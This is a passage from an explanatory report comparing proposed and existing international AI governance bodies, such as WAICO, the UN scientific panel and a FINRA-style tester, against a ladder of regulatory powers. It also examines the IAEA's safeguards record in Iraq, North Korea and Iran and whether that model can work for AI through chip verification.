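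The largest increase in power is from certifying to inspecting. A developer that expects to fail can avoid certification by not applying, unless a law requires the certificate. An inspector can visit without an application, as staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do at nuclear sites in states that have signed the necessary agreements.

A body can hold a high power without holding the lower ones. The UN Security Council can order sanctions that every UN member must apply, but it writes no technical standards. National law can make a weak body very influential. If 40 governments made the hacking test compulsory, the body that wrote it would probably keep a larger number of dangerous models off the market than an inspectorate that the main AI-producing countries had refused to join. Three useful questions about each body are therefore whom it would bind, who would pay for it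 and whether it could stop a model.

### The UN's panel and its Dialogue

The UN has bodies at the two lowest levels of power, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments promised both in the Pact for the Future, a broad UN agreement of September 2024. They created both through one resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), adopted on 26 August 2025. A late draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited their work to non-military AI, which would exclude a hacking model that an army built for its own use.

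The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research and write one summary report a year, which must be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. They also write shorter papers. The first, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, came out on 21 September 2026, the same day Finland and Norway launched their statement on frontier AI (WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026)).

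The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, used the occasion to encourage outside experts, including those at frontier AI labs and safety institutes, to engage with the panel. Their help matters because the panel has no right to examine unreleased models, so its knowledge of the newest systems depends largely on what developers and national institutes choose to publish or share.

The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners once a year. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in 2027. The UN secretariat supports both bodies, so UN members pay for them. Neither body can impose binding rules on a state or company, or block an AI model.

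Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that these UN initiatives can't lead to binding law on AI and notes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate it. He thinks the UN should have taken on the role of regulator and that its failure to do so has left an opening for newcomers. His account of the UN's powers seems fair, but the panel still fills a gap because most of the UN's 193 members can't test a frontier model themselves and would otherwise have to rely on what the developers tell them.

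### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, with Guterres present, 29 states signed a China-led agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026), the founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By 12 August, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, was referring to 38 founding states.

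No member of the G7 group of rich democracies or of the EU has signed. In *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article for the newspaper Kommersant, the Russian analyst Sytnik adds that Bangladesh chose to be an observer and Singapore was still considering an invitation. Of the 11 members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, seven signed: China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Iran. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not.

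#### What it may do

WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its founding agreement gives it six functions, which Magliveras sets out:

- a platform to match supply and demand for AI among members;
- cooperation on training and other capacity building;
- alignment of national AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- joint research and open-source development;
- support for global AI governance that converges with the UN's process;
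- cooperation with other international organisations.

None of WAICO's six functions gives it the right to test a model, license a company or enter a data centre. It therefore reaches the standards rung at most, and even there its role is to bring national rules and standards closer together. Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO might one day produce binding rules without a further treaty, but none of the six functions clearly allows that, and states rarely accept such duties by implication. The agreement currently binds governments to pay dues and follow the organisation's procedures, and puts no duties on AI companies.

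The platform for matching supply and demand has no counterpart in the UN's bodies and suggests that WAICO has a different purpose. Sytnik's case for a new organisation is that the UN gives 193 states a place to agree on principles but does not distribute chips, cloud capacity or rights to models. Alongside WAICO, Beijing has promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses, centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. These are public benefits, and a poor country might reasonably value them more than a seat at a safety conference. But WAICO would deliver them more as an aid agency than as a regulator, and investors would not have to prove that their projects benefit the public.

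#### How it votes

All members sit on the Council, which takes the decisions, and each has one vote. The only other permanent organ is the secretariat, which runs the organisation. The Council's quorum is two-thirds of its members. It decides by consensus if it can, and by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting if every effort at consensus fails.

With 38 members, 26 would have to attend. If all 26 voted, 18 members, fewer than half the total, could carry a decision. With the original 29 members, the figures would be 20 and 14. (Magliveras gives 13, but that is less than two-thirds of 20.) China has one vote, like every other member, so it can neither pass a decision alone nor veto one.

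The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it, and with three members, two would make a quorum. Magliveras warns that a single vote in favour could then carry a decision. That could happen only if the other state abstained, because if both voted, a two-thirds majority would require both votes. His broader worry still holds, because until more states ratify, the "world" organisation could consist of a handful of governments.

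China ratified first, in early November (Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026)). Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, then signed a decree accepting the agreement (Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026)). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement enters into force, but this may be a confusion with Russia's decree, which took effect that day. The agreement needs three states to enter into force, and Russia would be only the second.

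WAICO's members are already making proposals, although the legal position is still unclear. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit in Beijing, where Iran's delegates asked for a department for AI ethics. One of them said that some members liked the idea. The request suggests that the founding agreement provides little for such work.

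#### Who pays, and what is missing

The Council sets the scale for members' annual contributions. It starts from each state's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates the world's postal services, and may adjust for wealth. Magliveras can't see why the founders chose this model. A state that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and settle what it owes.

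WAICO may also take money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn income from joint projects. The Council has to approve each gift, and gifts may not distort the organisation's purposes. But Sytnik notes that the agreement doesn't cap any one donor's share, require a public register of donations or provide a procedure for conflicts of interest. With the Council's approval, an AI company could in principle fund the body that coordinates standards for its products.

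Sytnik finds other gaps. WAICO has no permanent, independent source of scientific advice, although it intends to help align technical standards. The Council must consider geographical balance when it elects a chair, but the chair does not have to rotate between regions. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. A member that thought a proposed standard favoured Chinese companies' products could object and vote against it, but would have no neutral experts to consult and nowhere to appeal.

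The Business Times' *Waico*, an opinion article from Singapore, argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without official authority. Sytnik's account of Chinese policy offers some support for this, because China already writes its national requirements into contracts and aid programmes abroad. A ministry that trains its staff in Shanghai and runs Chinese systems may adopt Chinese standards without being ordered to. WAICO is too new for anyone to measure that effect, and such influence would not prevent the release of a dangerous model.

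### The Finnish and Norwegian statement

The September statement calls for something stronger. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text and lists 22 signatories. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and the other 21 represent 20 countries, because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps because Finland appears twice. South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan signed both this statement and the WAICO agreement, so some governments evidently don't regard the two as rivals.

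The leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

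The request for a mandatory test is addressed to companies, which can't impose a legal duty on themselves. A government would have to write the test into law, and the leaders do not promise to do so in their own countries. They also do not say who would pay for the evaluators that every region is supposed to have.

The proposed institution's strength depends on what "enable verification" means in its list of tasks. The phrase could mean that the institution sends its own inspectors, or that it develops testing methods and leaves states to check one another. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That comparison suggests inspectors, but the leaders' text leaves both meanings possible.

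Even on the stronger reading, the institution could not stop a model. If the hospital-hacking model crossed a threshold, which the text doesn't name, the institution would call a meeting, and governments would have to agree on what to do. *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), published by the French trade publication ChannelNews, described the plan as a global regulatory body under the UN. That goes well beyond the text's request to explore creating an institution with no power to give orders.

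Dario Amodei of Anthropic made more specific suggestions to the UN Security Council two days later. ChannelNews reports that he proposed starting with narrow agreements every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification that would let states see what frontier models can do and check whether others were keeping their commitments. He asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for reporting serious incidents. A ban with verification would need powers near the top of the ladder, but in that account Amodei does not name a body to hold them. The ban would also cover only one use of AI, not the models themselves.

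On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered governments and seven companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, in support of a common text. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the developers committed to report known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would list the non-sensitive results.

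This is the only initiative here in which developers accept that they should be able to interrupt a model, but each company would operate its own switch. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, and the Paris text creates no institution to check whether the switches exist.

### What OpenAI, Ramaphosa and Gates have proposed

OpenAI backed a global AI body in May 2026, several months before the Finnish and Norwegian leaders did. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a formal, US-led organisation of governments that would include China. It would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. It could also give rival powers somewhere to talk when relations are bad.

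On the ladder, this body's powers would be hosting talks and setting standards. It could influence a release only if governments coordinated a policy and enforced it at home. The account doesn't cover who would pay or whether any member would have to follow the benchmarks. Including China would still distinguish this body from the September statement, which neither Washington nor Beijing signed.

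South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, also signed the September statement. Earlier that month, at the BRICS summit in New Delhi, he had proposed an international system for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. According to the African news site iAfrica, the system would come with principles for meaningful human control, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that become stronger as models become more capable, and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity.

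Ramaphosa compared AI to aviation, medicines, nuclear power and finance, where outside oversight is standard. Unlike most advocates of AI safety, he also insists that poorer countries should get the means to build AI at the same time as they accept rules for it. iAfrica notes that South Africa has no national AI policy. Its government withdrew a draft in April 2026 after readers found made-up academic citations in it.

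Whether his mechanism would only assess models or have stronger powers depends on its access to them. BRICS evaluators could download and test open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run, and many of the best of these come from China. They could also test American products from outside, as any customer can. They could examine a closed model before its release only if the developer agreed or a government forced it to, and no BRICS government can force OpenAI or Anthropic to do so.

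Compulsory incident reporting would likewise need a law in each member state. The summit doesn't seem to have taken the idea far. Sytnik's account of the leaders' declaration includes work on standards, a training platform, business incubators, an innovation fund and a research repository, but no evaluation mechanism. BRICS has no permanent AI institution that could run one.

In a 2023 essay, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates briefly proposed that governments consider a global body for AI similar to the IAEA. If they copied the agency closely, the body would have inspectors, and its member states would pay for it and be bound by the agreements they signed. The comparison alone doesn't settle what the inspectors would look for or what would happen to a model that failed inspection, because a model is software and the IAEA's inspectors mostly count nuclear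 material.

### Demis Hassabis's testing body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a US-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) to test AI models. FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. It writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines and fines them, and can expel them. Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public has to belong, and members' fees provide most of FINRA's money.

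FINRA can inspect and punish, which neither WAICO nor the UN's panel can do. An AI version with the same powers could make a company withhold the hospital-hacking model until it passed a test. It would be stronger than any of the global bodies above, but it would not be a global regulator, because its authority would come from American law and other governments would have no vote in it. It could do nothing about a Chinese developer with no business in the United States, though it might reach foreign developers for as long as they wanted American customers, as US drug law does.

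The body's power would also depend heavily on whether membership was compulsory. Federal law leaves brokers little choice but to belong to FINRA. Without a similar law for AI, developers could decline the body's testing, and it would rank at best among the bodies that certify. Funding could also be a problem. Thousands of brokerage firms pay for FINRA, so it depends little on any one of them. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a tester funded by their fees would be more exposed to regulatory capture.

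### Which rungs are occupied

| Body or proposal | Strongest power | Who would be bound | Who would pay | Could it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel (exists) | Assessing the science | Nobody | UN members | No |
| UN Global Dialogue (exists) | Hosting talks | Nobody | UN members | No |
| WAICO (founded, ratification under way) | Aligning standards | Member states, for dues and procedures | Members, plus approved gifts and project income | No |
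| Institution in the September statement | Setting standards, perhaps inspecting | Undecided | Undecided | No, but it could call a meeting |
| OpenAI's US-led body with China | Setting standards | Undecided | Undecided | No |
| Ramaphosa's BRICS mechanism | Assessing models, perhaps certifying | BRICS members, if they agreed | Undecided | No |
| Gates's agency | Inspecting, if it copied the IAEA | States that joined | Member states, if it copied the IAEA | Undecided |
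| Hassabis's testing body | Punishing, if it copied FINRA | Companies under US law | Companies, if it copied FINRA | Only in the US market |

Existing bodies occupy the three lowest rungs, though WAICO has barely begun on standards. The OECD also works on standards, and adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019 that it revised in 2024. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, concluded a convention on AI in September 2024. According to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it by August 2026 and none had ratified it.

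No global body certifies AI. Robert Trager, a researcher at Oxford University, has proposed a standards body that would certify countries. No global body inspects AI either, and the institution in the September statement would do so only if governments read "enable verification" in the strongest sense. No global body can forbid a model. Jaan Tallinn's moratorium on training new models would need one that could, or governments willing to enforce the ban on their own companies and on one another.

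One regional body already holds the strongest power. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models and, in serious cases, order a model off the EU market. It can do this because the 27 member states had agreed to common laws and a common court long before they considered regulating AI. The Commission has no say over what a company releases elsewhere.

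## How the International Atomic Energy Agency works

Støre and Gates have both compared the AI body they want to the IAEA, which can inspect but cannot forbid or punish. Before creating it, governments considered a much stronger body but failed to agree on one.

### The Baruch Plan and "Atoms for Peace"

In June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. It would license and inspect all other nuclear activities. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

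Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, a problem that underlay the plan and still exists. Baruch's advisers doubted that inspectors could police enrichment plants run by rival governments. If only the authority could run such plants, discovering any other plant would prove that somebody was cheating.

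The Soviet Union objected that the Americans would keep their bombs until the system was working, while everyone else opened their territory and gave up the right to build any. It wanted the weapons banned first. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain in 1952.

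By then it was too late to keep the technology in one place. On 8 December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a much more modest international agency. Governments would give some of their nuclear material to the agency, which would store it and supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. The agency's founding treaty, called its statute, took effect on 29 July 1957.

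The statute still has detailed rules for this uranium bank, which must protect its stocks from theft, sabotage and bad weather. The statute also includes guards in the agency's staff. But governments mostly chose to supply one another directly, so the bank never became the agency's main activity.

### Help in return for inspection

Under Article II of its statute, the IAEA is meant to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". It must also ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. The agency therefore both promotes nuclear technology and inspects it.

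A government that wants the agency's help with a nuclear project has to explain what the project is for. The Board of Governors, which now has 35 member states, considers whether the project is useful and feasible, whether its safety plans are adequate, whether the applicant could find the money or materials elsewhere, and what poorer regions need. This is a kind of benefit test, though it applies only to governments that ask for help. A successful applicant promises not to use the help for military purposes and accepts inspection.

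Much of the IAEA's help has little to do with power stations. Examples in a 2025 IAEA statement include mammography machines for Latin America, training for cancer specialists, and a food programme with 23 participating countries.

At first, inspectors could check only what the agency had supplied or what a state asked them to check. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. They also agreed to accept safeguards, the agency's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised them access to the technology.

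The strictest duties fall on states that have no nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep theirs: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They don't have to accept safeguards, though all five have volunteered some facilities. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency doesn't have access to all of their nuclear sites, and they can withdraw material from safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and inspectors there check only particular sites and items.

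### From declaration to inspection

A state that joins the treaty signs a safeguards agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. It also has to describe each facility's layout and how material moves through it. Under the agency's current rules, it must do this for a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, which gives inspectors years to plan.

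The operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the state sends reports to the agency. At most reactors this means counting fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into the core. In a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, the operator has to weigh and sample the material. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure.

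Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. It should end the year with 510 kg. If the inspectors measure 506 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for. Some of it may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly off, or somebody may have taken it. In a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, enough for several bombs, so inspectors of large plants can't rely on the annual accounts alone.

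Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera over a storage pool records whether anyone has moved fuel. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". If a camera stops or a seal breaks, inspectors may have to measure all the material again.

During a visit, inspectors check the accounting records, count and measure items, test the seals, and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also look for attempts to deceive them. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists several, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site for the inspection.

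### What inspectors count, and how fast

The agency measures possible losses of nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", allowing for what a bomb maker would lose in processing. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

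The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming the state had already built the necessary plants and tested everything else. The shorter that time, the more often inspectors should check.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Usual time limit for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal; 1 to 3 weeks from other forms | 1 month |
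| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous nuclear materials, inspectors might raise the alarm only after a state had made the metal parts for a weapon. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's guideline that detection time should roughly match conversion time, which is the time needed to turn the material into those parts. But inspectors check separated material monthly, and a state could make the parts in less than a month. This assumes the state has everything else ready, which few would.

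The quantities are also open to dispute. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg of plutonium, half the agency's, as Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg. Moore calculates that halving the agency's figure would require inspections about twice as often. The agency's members would have to pay for these, so the choice of threshold is partly a budget decision.

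### What happens when a state breaks the rules

Inspectors report a violation to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. Each of the Board's 35 members has one vote, and none has a veto. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct the violation and must report it to all IAEA member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

The agency's own penalties are mild, especially for a government that doesn't need its help. The Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of material or equipment supplied through the agency. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can suspend a persistent offender's rights by a two-thirds majority.

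The Security Council decides on tougher sanctions, which require nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The permanent members are the same five states that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, and any of them can use its veto to protect itself or a friendly state.

### Iraq and the stronger powers of 1997

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the agency's inspectors check its declared nuclear material. Through the 1980s the inspectors reported nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the agency's inspectors visited regularly, but in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

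The agency's accounts of the material Iraq declared had been mostly right, but it had few means of finding what Iraq had not declared. In 1993 it began a review called Programme 93+2, which separated improvements it could make under existing agreements from those that needed new legal authority. The second group led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

A state that accepts the Additional Protocol has to declare much more, including uranium mines, research connected with the fuel cycle, and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. Those traces can show what a building was used for, even if its owners emptied it long ago.

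The Additional Protocol is voluntary. On 30 June 2025, 144 states had one in force and 47 had a safeguards agreement without one, according to the IAEA. Even with the protocol, inspectors may need years to conclude that a country has no hidden nuclear activity. In June 2026 the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, said the agency had reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both a safeguards agreement and the protocol.

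Syria, which had no Additional Protocol, is an example of what the agency can still miss. Israel bombed a building there in 2007, and the agency spent almost two decades trying to establish what it was. In September 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, published information that Assad's government had built a reactor capable of producing material for weapons (Báo Quảng Ninh's *IAEA dự báo điện hạt nhân toàn cầu có thể tăng*).

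### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. The inspectors asked to see two sites where they suspected the waste from this work was stored.

North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it was leaving the treaty. The Board reported it to the Security Council, which urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which in 1994 froze its plutonium programme, with the agency's inspectors watching, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 over American accusations of secret enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the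 treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, after which the Council imposed sanctions.

The agency did its best detective work in North Korea, where inspectors caught a false declaration within months from a few samples. The case also had the agency's worst outcome, because no one who received the inspectors' report could or would make North Korea stop. Grossi warned in October 2026 that the country's nuclear programme was still growing without any monitoring by the agency.

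### Iran

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran, a member of the treaty, was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then uncovered years of undeclared nuclear work. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered it to stop certain activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it refused, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions in exchange for limits on enrichment and unusually close inspection. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, Iran then exceeded the limits, and the UN sanctions returned in 2025.

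On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By the end of the month, the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and would need only a little more enrichment to reach weapons grade, around 90 per cent.

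Inspectors later returned to the sites that had not been hit, but Iran kept them out of the three bombed enrichment sites. A new war in February 2026 stopped their work altogether for several months, and since then they have had access only to the Bushehr power station. By November 2026 the agency had not checked the enriched uranium for 17 months, though its goal is to check such material monthly. It reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

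In 2026, the IAEA reported that Iran had told it that the attacks made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". This argument is somewhat convincing for tunnels full of rubble, but much less so for undamaged sites, which Iran has also closed to inspectors. Grossi insists that a state can't suspend its obligations on its own. Satellite images have shown no rebuilding, but he told the Security Council that they could not replace access on the ground (RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)).

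The Board put off reporting the 2025 finding three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). On 9 September 2026 it voted to report it, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both have vetoes in the Security Council, so new sanctions are unlikely. The same procedure led to sanctions after 2006, when the permanent members agreed.

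### Safety standards without licences

The agency also writes standards meant to protect people from radiation and prevent accidents. Under its statute, these bind its own operations and the projects it assists, and otherwise apply only if a state asks. Many governments copy them into national law. The agency sends expert teams to review reactors when a government invites them.

National regulators, not the International Atomic Energy Agency, license nuclear reactors. In the United States, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a plant may open and whether it must close. Even if a reactor met none of the agency's standards, the agency could only advise and publicise, and only the national government could shut the reactor down. At Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia occupies, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has repeatedly warned about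 power cuts and nearby fighting, but he cannot order either army to leave.

### Inspectors and money

In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities and other locations, and the agency drew conclusions for 179 states (Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*). That is an average of about 38 inspectors in the field each day. They monitor material equal to about 250,000 significant quantities, according to Grossi, as reported by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk.

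The agency's regular budget has been a little over €400 million a year in the mid-2020s, and more than a third of it goes to safeguards. Members pay according to a scale modelled on the UN's, and the United States pays about a quarter. A state that falls two years behind normally loses its vote. According to the financial site AllMind, members were roughly €135 million behind on their payments in late 2025, and the shortfall threatened the agency's ability to pay its staff.

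## Whether the nuclear agency is a good model for AI

The IAEA is short of money, can't get into Iran's bombed enrichment sites and failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Politicians and AI companies still cite it as a model for regulating AI, mainly because few other organisations send inspectors into countries' most sensitive buildings.

Those inspections are possible because nuclear material is scarce and countable, physicists know roughly how much of it makes a bomb, and a state usually needs weeks or months to turn it into a weapon. Power-station fuel also differs physically from bomb material, so the agency can help a state with fuel while watching for bomb material. An AI inspectorate would need the same advantages or good substitutes for them.

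### From OpenAI's proposal to the race to lead the UN

Bill Gates compared AI with nuclear technology in 2019, calling them "both promising and dangerous", according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. The idea of an agency became prominent in May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer could deploy a model. Projects below the threshold would be exempt, and each country would decide what an AI may say.

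The body that OpenAI's leaders proposed would be stronger than the IAEA, which cannot close a reactor. It would in effect combine the agency's inspectors with the licensing powers of a national nuclear regulator.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in June 2023 that he would be "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency (El.kz's *UN chief supports creation of artificial intelligence agency* (2023)). A month later he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a UN body modelled on the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The first inspects, the second writes standards and the third reviews science. He also warned that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace" (Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). On 24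 November 2026 he was still asking the Council for common methods to verify AI risks and for independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat and one of eight candidates to succeed him, went further on 16 September 2026 and called for governments to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons (AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026)). She also said that the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future (Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026)). Taken literally, her proposal would do little to constrain those two countries, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets both keep their weapons and doesn't oblige them to accept safeguards.

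Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA and was also a candidate for UN Secretary-General, told a UN debate in July that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" makes an IAEA for AI difficult. He preferred a platform where governments and others could agree on rules of behaviour (Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race*). Grossi knows the agency's limits better than most of its supporters, but he was also seeking votes from governments that might not want a strong regulator.

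Academics are divided too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, and most of those also stress that parts of it fit AI badly.

### Counting chips instead of uranium

A state without plutonium or highly enriched uranium can't build a nuclear weapon, however good its scientists are. Inspectors can measure the signatures these materials give off, and a tiny trace can expose a secret site. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that AI has no equivalent material because it is essentially software, and that containing it would be difficult if not impossible.

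People who want an inspectorate reply that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that chips are the least intrusive thing for inspectors to count, because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to find.

Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because many countries mine uranium but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Those companies depend on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could count the machines in a factory, or measure its floor area, to work out the largest number of chips it could have made.

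Keeping track of chips after they leave the factory has proved harder. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, enough for 28 clusters of 5,000 chips. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

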